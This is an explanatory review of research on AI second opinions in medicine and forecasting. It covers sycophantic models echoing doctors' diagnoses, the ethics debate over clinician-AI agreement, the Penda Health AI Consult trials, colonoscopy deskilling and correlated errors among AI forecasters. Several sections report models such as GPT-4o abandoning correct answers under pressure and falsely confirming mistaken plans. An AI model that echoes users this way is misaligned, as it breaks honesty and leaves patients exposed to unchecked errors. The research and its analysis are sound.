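GPT-4o is close to what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, which adopts another's view whether or not it is true, so persuading it gives a doctor almost no evidence of being right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was about four times as likely to change its answer after a correct argument as after a wrong one, so persuading it is stronger evidence. But it kept its answer after nearly three quarters of the correct arguments.

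Xiao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they retrained models to resist pressure. Llama-3.1-8B originally abandoned 98% of its correct answers under pressure. Changing its instructions reduced this to 92%, while retraining reduced it to 0.2%. But a model retrained this way corrected a wrong answer only 60% of the time when the researchers gave it valid evidence against that answer. Another training method achieved 98%, but the model then abandoned correct answers much more easily under pressure.

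GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest models in these experiments are about a year old. Echoing rates differ so much between models that a hospital would have to measure the rate in the one it uses. It could run the same cases through the model with and without the doctors' answers, as Lopez and colleagues did, which would take none of the doctors' time.

### Should anyone check when the doctor and the AI agree?

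Medical ethicists have debated whether agreement with an AI should settle a diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician may go ahead if the AI confirms their diagnosis but should get another physician's opinion if the AI contradicts it.

Kempt and Nagel start with disagreement between two doctors. The physician in charge has to justify going against an equally qualified colleague, and the two can settle the matter by exchanging reasons. An AI often can't give its reasons, so the physician can neither confirm its answer nor explain why it is wrong. A second human can provide the discussion that the AI can't. When the two opinions match, Kempt and Nagel think the physician doesn't have to provide this justification, because there is no reason to suspect a mistake.

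Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can find out whether one opinion supports the other only by comparing their reasons. A physician can't do this with an opaque AI. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement calls for another human opinion, so does agreement. But they note that a second physician on every case would wipe out the time the AI was supposed to save, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule altogether. They also suggest using AI systems that doctors can interpret and training doctors to oversee them.

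We can test both positions with the worked example. Suppose a second doctor is also right 80% of the time, errs independently of the first doctor and the AI, and has the final word when those two disagree. Kempt and Nagel's rule then gives these results per 100 cases.

| | Independent AI | Echoing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the second doctor | 29 | 20.3 |
| Errors in agreed cases, which nobody rechecks | 3 | 8.1 |
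| Errors by the second doctor | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Total errors | 8.8 | 12.2 |

In both columns, the rule leads to fewer errors than the 20 the first doctor would make alone. With the echoing AI, fewer cases need a second doctor, which a hospital might take as a sign of quality, but total errors are more than a third higher than with the independent AI. Two thirds of those errors are false confirmations in cases that nobody rechecks, compared with one third when the AI is independent.

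Under Jongsma and Sand's argument, the second doctor would also read the agreed cases. A majority vote would make this pointless, because on a yes-or-no question the first doctor and the AI would always outvote the second doctor. The extra opinion helps only if an objection reopens the case. With an independent AI, the second doctor would read 71 agreed cases and object to 16, of which 2.4 would be real errors. With an echoing AI, the second doctor would read about 80 and object to 21, of which 6.5 would be real errors. Each error found would therefore take about 30 extra readings with an independent AI and 12 with an echoing one. This makes Kempt and Nagel's rule much easier to defend if the AI hasn't seen the doctor's answer.

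A later paper, *AI and XAI second opinion*, argues that resolving the dispute depends on how common false confirmation is and how much harm it does. It describes these errors as exceedingly difficult to detect. This is true in everyday practice, where nothing prompts anyone to look again, but researchers can count the errors in experiments where the correct answers are known.

In the experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, the endoscopists' unaided answers matched the AI's in 724 decisions, and both were wrong in 84 of them, or 11.6%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 7.4%. The software analysed the videos rather than the endoscopists' opinions, so neither could have echoed the other. Some cases probably misled both, so even an AI that sees only the case doesn't guarantee the 4.2% in the example. An AI that echoed the endoscopists would have added to these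 false confirmations.

*Agree to disagree* was followed by *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026), by the same authors and a colleague. The later paper criticises the assumption that agreement is unproblematic and questions whether a second physician can always resolve a disagreement. It imagines a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a high risk of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient. Waiting for another opinion could do harm, and the second physician might recommend a third treatment. Yes-or-no examples leave out both problems, and also the possible benefit that disagreement might lead the physician to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners instead.

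### Keeping the doctor's answer from the AI

The most direct remedy for echoing is to give the AI the case without the doctor's answer. Telling the AI to ignore the answer did not work reliably for Everett and colleagues or for Lopez and colleagues, so the software has to keep it out of the AI's input. In the example, this lowers the errors under Kempt and Nagel's rule from 12.2 to 8.8 per 100 cases. It also raises the number of cases sent to a second doctor from 20 to 29, because the AI no longer echoes the doctor in some cases where it would otherwise disagree.

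In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel worry about influence in the other direction, from the AI to the physician. A physician who saw the AI's diagnosis first could work backwards to justify it, so they suggest a "merely reactive" system that answers only after the physician has. This protects the physician's judgment, but if "reactive" means that the system responds to the physician's diagnosis, that diagnosis could influence the AI's. A program can protect both by saving the physician's answer, running the AI on the case without it, and only then showing both answers.

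The physician's opinion can still influence the AI through the case description. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may emphasize the cough and omit a swollen leg, which could be a sign of a blood clot. Lopez and colleagues removed the clinicians' reasoning from their case descriptions, but ordinary referral notes often include it. Giving the AI the original test results and records would reduce this problem, though doctors also decide which tests to order.

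Withholding the doctor's answer from the AI is a disadvantage when the doctor wants criticism. An AI that sees only the case can offer a different diagnosis, but it can't point out that the doctor has misread a blood test or overlooked a finding that doesn't fit. The program in Everett and colleagues' trial criticised physicians' diagnoses, and the physicians' scores improved after they used it. Without the answer, the AI also can't draw on a good doctor's reasoning.

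A hospital could get both an independent second opinion and a critique of the doctor's diagnosis by using two separate AI sessions. In the first, the AI would see only the case, and the software would save its diagnosis as the second opinion. In the second, the AI would receive the doctor's diagnosis and reasoning and look for faults. Everett and colleagues asked for the same two steps within one conversation, where the model could read the doctor's answers while producing its own.

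An AI that has seen a doctor's diagnosis isn't giving an independent opinion, but its criticism can still be useful because the doctor can check it. If the criticism is that the diagnosis doesn't explain the patient's low sodium, the doctor can look at the sodium result and decide whether the objection holds. But if the AI finds no fault, the doctor has no similar way to check its agreement.

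## What happens in clinics that use AI checks every day?

Most evidence so far comes from experiments in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer. In a clinic, the patient is in the room, others are waiting, and the clinician may work with the same AI for months. The best evidence from these conditions comes from Penda Health, a private company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its clinicians use AI Consult, a program that reviews their notes during a visit, and researchers have studied it three times. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who aren't physicians but can diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a supervised year.

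### How AI Consult works

Penda introduced the early version in February 2024. Clinicians clicked a button in the electronic record, chose a kind of feedback, such as a full consultation or a treatment plan, and received written comments from GPT-4o on their notes so far. They used it in 47% of visits between July and September 2024.

The later version, introduced in January 2025, runs without a click. Whenever a clinician finishes entering the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medication and moves to another field, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which replies within about three seconds. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

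At first, Penda ran the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Doctors in laboratory experiments don't face this awkwardness when they change their minds.

Both versions are human-first because the clinician writes something before the AI comments on it. But the AI reads the clinician's diagnosis and treatment plan, so its opinion isn't independent of theirs. GPT-4o often repeated doctors' mistakes in the tests by Lopez and colleagues, and could do the same here by approving a mistaken plan.

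### Did clinicians follow the wrong advice?

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button for a full consultation. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 917 visits (62%). Often there was nothing to fix, but in 362 visits they kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

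The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes 58% of the time. The reviewers also found a safety concern in 547 of the notes that clinicians had written before consulting the AI. Clinicians then removed the risk in 67 visits and reduced it in 51, which makes 118, or 22%. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but its results give this split.)

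Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the two percentages from Penda measure different things and can't show whether this is true. If it were, the clinicians would have been remarkably poor at telling good advice from bad. The doctors in the laboratory experiments rejected plenty of good advice, but they usually followed it at least as often as bad advice.

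Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and the AI approves it. The antibiotic stays in the final notes, so the clinician appears to have followed harmful advice, even though they changed nothing. This is false confirmation, not over-reliance. But to reduce a risk, a clinician has to change the notes. A clinician who never read the AI's comments would therefore seem to adopt every mistaken approval and would never reduce a risk on its advice.

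Such approvals seem to have been common. The reviewers rated 37 pieces of advice as major safety concerns, and a later audit found that most of these were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes. The AI also left out an important possible diagnosis in 37 of all 115 harmful responses (the matching number is a coincidence), and a clinician can follow that kind of advice only by doing nothing.

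If all 37 of those omissions were among the 67 harmful responses that reached the notes, clinicians adopted 30 of the other 78 harmful responses, or 38%. If we count only the visits where clinicians either reduced a risk or ignored good advice about it, they acted on about 25% of the helpful advice (118 of 480). The gap between the two rates is then less than half as large, and in some of the remaining 30 cases clinicians may also have approved existing mistakes. A fair test would count only advice that contradicted the clinician, as Guo and colleagues do when they measure reliance.

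It's also unclear how much of the advice was harmful. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and the audit found that many were matters of judgment. Penda's staff had earlier checked about 100 responses and rated none as unsafe. If 7.8% had been harmful by the staff's standard, the chance of finding none would have been well under 1 in 1,000, so the reviewers were probably stricter than the staff.

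The evidence that clinicians ignored good advice is stronger. They may have done so partly because they had stopped trusting the tool. In a parallel study, they said they lost confidence in it when its advice didn't fit their clinics, which sometimes lacked the drugs or tests it suggested. It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

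### Fewer errors, after some coaching

Penda gave the later version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without it, a total of 39,849 (though the two groups it describes add up to 39,579). Physicians who knew nothing about the AI rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected these physicians and co-wrote the paper.

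Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but they didn't know which group each visit came from, so their disagreements should add more noise than bias to the comparison.

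These results come from the seven weeks after an initial month of use. In that first month, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, too little to distinguish from no effect. At the start, clinicians finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. The rate was similar in the other group, whose software recorded alerts without showing them.

Penda then campaigned to get clinicians to use the tool. Colleagues coached them, and managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against others. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Ranking clinicians this way rewards them for agreeing with the AI whether or not it is right, so its value depends on how accurate the alerts are. Korom and colleagues compared the final alert colour with the physicians'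 ratings.

| Final response from AI Consult | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Red | 46% | 68% |

The colours helped identify errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not in the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% for all three colours. A green tick was also weak reassurance, since the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the AI had no concerns about treatment. The physicians may have been wrong about some of these, but the rest are false confirmations, or would have been if the clinician had seen the tick.

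### A trial that followed the patients

Penda's clinicians then took part in a trial that tested whether patients do better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the later version and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm, such as from a missed diagnosis.

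Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Neither result is clear evidence of a difference. They point in opposite directions partly because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

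A panel of family physicians rated 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. These give better evidence about reliance than the earlier review because a red alert challenges something the clinician has written. The panel judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 150 of the 232 rejections were of good advice. The paper's summary figures don't include how often clinicians rejected the 42 bad alerts, so we can't tell from them how well clinicians distinguished good advice from bad.

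The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases and unjustified in 716. In at least 484 of the unjustified cases, the clinician had followed the advice at least in part. The physicians in the sepsis experiment seemed to benefit from moving only partway toward a poor recommendation. At Penda, most of the recommendations were good, and following them only in part usually left some of the problem in place.

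### How all three results can be true

Clinicians ignored most of the early version's helpful advice. With the later version, they made fewer errors, but their patients had about as many treatment failures as without it. The first two results are easy to reconcile because the later version checked every visit and put its most serious warnings on the screen, and Penda coached clinicians to respond to them. The trial added no incentives of this kind and notes were still better with the AI, so coaching can't be the whole explanation. But many of the clinicians may have remembered the coaching, because the trial began only four days after the earlier comparison ended.

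Better notes also don't necessarily mean better care. The raters in both studies judged diagnosis and treatment from what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the comparison, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without it. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the same kind of notes, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest this may be because a language model had also assessed the notes during the visit. Clinicians may have partly been learning to write notes that such a model rates well.

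The trial included several measures that depend less on how well a note is written. The two groups gave antibiotics to feverish patients about equally often (76% with AI and 79% without), and the trial detected no difference in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these figures come from small groups of patients. The AI group spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, a saving that exceeds the 4 cents it cost to run the AI.

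Even if care improved as much as the notes suggest, the trial would probably not have detected the benefit to patients. Clinicians made treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed in only 2%, because most people with a cough or an upset stomach recover whatever the clinician does. If every failure resulted from a treatment error and AI Consult prevented 13% of those failures, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%, or about 12 fewer failures in a group of 4,693 patients. Chance alone would typically change the difference between the groups by about 13 failures. A trial would need more than 40,000 patients per group to detect that effect reliably, while this one was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate.

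Good care might make some patients more likely to seek care elsewhere. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. A patient who wanted an antibiotic and didn't get one may go to another clinic. A study that used unplanned visits as an outcome would then miss some of the benefit of better prescribing, or even count it as harm.

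### Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

All the safeguards that begin with a doctor's own answer assume that doctors continue to judge well without AI. Months of AI use could make their judgment worse if they practise less or pay less attention, or better if they learn from the corrections.

The most discussed evidence of a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor is still looking, rather than giving a second opinion afterwards, so the doctor may never form a separate first judgment. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors continued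 to do some examinations without it.

In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months or so afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing only the examinations done after the AI arrived would make it look helpful, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials of this software may have exaggerated its benefit for the same reason.

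However, the study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The biggest drop, 12 points, was at the centre with the highest initial rate, as we would expect if that rate had been high partly by luck.

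Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are also unlikely to lose their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that the passage of time can't explain the drop, but it is also a reason to doubt that the AI eroded the doctors' skills. A loss of attention is more plausible. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when the AI was on, and a doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker might search less actively when the AI is off. The growths the doctors missed were probably not the most dangerous ones, since the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

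In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may turn their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear, so they recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The study can't show whether the doctors improved at anything else. In reply, three of the study's researchers call their findings "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

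A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

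| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no detectable loss after the AI was removed. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. In the table, they seem to keep part of this gain afterwards, but that part disappears after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it, and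 switching may make it harder to return to searching alone.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal". Sánchez searched for evidence across medicine until August 2026 and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Sánchez treats this evidence as a signal that needs confirmation.

### Learning to avoid the alerts

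The evidence from Penda suggests that clinicians learned to get more things right, by the AI's standards, before it corrected them. Korom and colleagues counted the visits in which the AI's first response to at least one part of the notes was red. In the AI group, the share fell from 45% to 35% over about eleven weeks, while in the group that couldn't see the alerts it stayed between 45% and 50%. Because Penda assigned clinicians to the groups at random and the same software assessed both, a change in the patients or in the AI is unlikely to explain the difference.

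AI Consult gives clinicians more chance to learn than the colonoscopy software does. A clinician using AI Consult writes down a treatment, then sees any objection and can compare the two. Doctors who follow the colonoscopy software's on-screen markers don't find out what they would have missed without them. This may be why the results differ, though nobody has compared the two kinds of AI on the same task.

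The fall in first alerts doesn't show that clinicians got better at working without the tool, because it was still on. By the time a clinician chose a treatment, the AI might already have commented on the symptoms and the diagnosis. First alerts about the patient's history fell too, which earlier comments in the same visit can't explain as easily. But clinicians can avoid some of those alerts by recording more information, which is useful but isn't the same as diagnosing better. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert.

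The alerts also depend on whether the clinician agrees with GPT-4o, so a clinician who learns to avoid them learns the model's mistakes along with its good advice. In the study by He and colleagues, novices who trained with AI became slightly more accurate on their own but shared more of their errors. If Penda's clinicians are learning in the same way, their first judgments may be becoming more accurate but less independent, even when they write them before seeing any advice.

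Penda could test this by using the silent mode from its comparison group to hide alerts from experienced users for a few weeks. Physicians could then rate the notes those clinicians wrote unaided and compare them with notes from colleagues who had never used AI Consult. They could also check whether the experienced users had come to make the same mistakes as one another and as the AI.

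## Do forecasters who consult AI come to agree with it and with each other?

The physicians who rated the notes of Penda's clinicians often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so it is hard to check whether the clinicians have come to share one another's mistakes. Errors are easier to measure in forecasting, because a forecaster gives a probability and the event either happens or doesn't. Platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's probabilities into a published forecast, which is more accurate when individual errors cancel out. If everyone consults the same AI, fewer of those errors may cancel out.

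### What a crowd gains from disagreement

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squared errors follow an exact rule, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to groups of AI models:

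error of the average forecast = average error of the members − variance of their forecasts

An AI can make forecasters more accurate on average without improving their combined forecast. Suppose two people forecast 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by 0.01, the variance of their forecasts. If an AI persuades both people to say 70%, their average error falls to 0.09, but the error of their average forecast is still 0.09.

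Some crowds gain little from combining their forecasts, so they have little of that benefit to lose if their members come to agree. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that a simple average or median often beats a randomly chosen member by only a modest margin.

### A bad assistant that seemed to help

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested AI help on 991 people recruited online (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Participants answered six questions about the end of that year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. The answers were quantities rather than probabilities, so the researchers measured how far each was from the true value. They scaled the errors so that questions with large numbers didn't dominate.

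Each participant had one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo. The good assistant was told to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, and the noisy assistant was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The comparison group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

| Error (lower is better) | Comparison group | Good assistant | Noisy assistant |
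|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The good assistant reduced the average person's error by 24%, and the noisy assistant reduced it by 28%. Schoenegger and colleagues found that shared advice did not consistently make the groups' combined answers worse, although they had predicted it would.

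The noisy assistant did give worse answers. When the researchers asked it the six questions directly, all its answers were too high, by between 13% and 471%, while the good assistant's were off by between 4% and 55%. But people guessing at an unfamiliar quantity can be wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand, so even a poor estimate corrects the wildest guesses if it is roughly the right size. The noisy assistant overestimated the number of commercial flights in operation by 46%, yet the average error of people who used it was less than a tenth of the comparison group's on that question. Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

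The results depend heavily on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have confused this with Bitcoin's price. People with the noisy assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, individual forecasts were still more accurate on average with the noisy assistant than in the comparison group, but the group's median forecast was nearly twice as far off as the comparison group's. We would expect this if the assistant corrected the wildest guesses, which barely affect a median, while pulling other people toward the same inflated number.

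This looks like the bone-age example, in which advice improved each radiologist's estimate but made large groups less accurate. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers dropped the question after seeing the results, leaving only five. Their description also doesn't make clear whether "group median" means the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors. If it means the second, the figures show that the typical person became less accurate, but they don't measure the accuracy of the group's combined answer.

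The experiment is not a clean test of a second opinion, because nobody recorded a forecast before using the chatbot. Participants had to send it at least one message but could otherwise ignore it, so some may never have seen its forecast. We therefore can't calculate how much weight they gave its advice or count how often they abandoned a better answer. The comparison group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done on their own. Comparing medians can't show whether people lost independence, since a group that copies a good forecast will have a good median. To measure convergence, researchers would have to check how much people's forecasts varied and how strongly their errors correlated.

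### Did ChatGPT move an expert crowd?

Spiro compared Metaculus crowd forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's launch. For each of the 179 questions, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 and its first after 1 February 2023. The AI forecasts came from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2025.

The crowd moved toward both the AI's forecasts (a correlation of 0.20) and the truth. Spiro used a regression to separate the two movements:

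change in the crowd's forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (AI's forecast − old forecast)

Suppose the crowd's forecast was 40%, the AI's was 70%, and the event later happened. The equation predicts that the crowd's forecast would rise 3.7 points toward the outcome and 0.7 points toward the AI's forecast, and fall 1.5 points from a general drift. If the AI had no influence, a coefficient for its forecast at least as far from zero as the observed 0.023 would occur by chance about 36% of the time (p = 0.36).

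The 0.023 works like a weight on advice for the whole crowd, as if the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way toward the AI's forecast, with a plausible range of −2.7% to 7.3%. People in advice experiments move 39% of the way toward the advice on average. If Metaculus published a simple average, nearly a fifth of its forecasters could have consulted an AI and moved that far without pushing the crowd's movement above 7.3%. Metaculus instead publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A minority who copied an AI might hardly affect that median, so the true share could be even larger.

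The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.023, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

The second forecast also came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when perhaps few forecasters used it regularly. None of the three models existed then, so their answers only approximate the advice forecasters could have received. If the approximation is poor, the estimated influence will be too close to zero. Forecasters also had good reason to ignore such advice. On Spiro's full set of 568 questions, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, while the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183 (lower is better). Skilled forecasters may resist advice anyway, as the security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues did.

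In Spiro's third analysis, the crowd's biases became less like the models' after ChatGPT launched. The correlation between the two by topic fell from 0.87 to −0.28. But the analysis covered only five topics and 60 questions from after the launch, so a change this large could easily be due to chance. The three analyses leave open whether forecasters converge on AI today, when the models are much better and more people use them. Spiro calls for an experiment that randomly gives some forecasters AI help and others none. It could also record everyone's first forecast and give some people the same model and others different ones, to test whether using the same model makes their errors more alike.

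### Does asking several models restore diversity?

Forecasters could consult different models to avoid sharing an adviser, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. The errors of Spiro's three models correlated at 0.77, which makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number of reviewers. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of models with that correlation.) The correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78, after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

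Surprising events inflate this correlation so much that even two people who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1. Questions about existing quantities avoid the problem because their answers don't depend on how events turn out. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on such questions and found an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than those from different families, so switching to another developer's model may not help much.

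Models can even make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

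Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent advisers would agree and be wrong. If three independent advisers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, their unanimous answers are wrong 1.5% of the time. If the same three instead share a single answer 77% of the time and judge independently otherwise, their errors have a correlation of 0.77. Their unanimous answers are then wrong about 17.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 20% for one adviser.

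Disagreement is normal even among accurate advisers. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the majority on 61% of questions, even though the majority is almost always right. If a large panel rarely splits on hard questions, its members probably share errors.

Combining models that make different forecasts can improve accuracy. Aitchison and colleagues at the AI forecasting company Mantic tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The most accurate combination used four different models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other well-known models. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by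 less than 0.1 points because the two were nearly interchangeable. These differences are small and were reported without confidence intervals. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) similarly found that three different models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while three copies of the same model did not.

A model's errors can be less correlated with a person's than with another model's. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) compared estimates of how much work software projects would take. In the one dataset that included human estimates, the errors of three statistical models correlated at 0.92 with one another but only at 0.31 to 0.34 with those of a person's first estimate. These models were simpler than chatbots. The low correlation doesn't prove that the person used different information, but it is still a reason to record a person's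 estimate before showing them a model's.

### AI forecasts as good as the best people's

Spiro's models were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, but AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

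The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

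Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters who answer the same questions at the same time. In its latest results, published on 1 December (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the latest results. A team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if they are much less accurate.

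Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on standard questions. But the experts he spoke to thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

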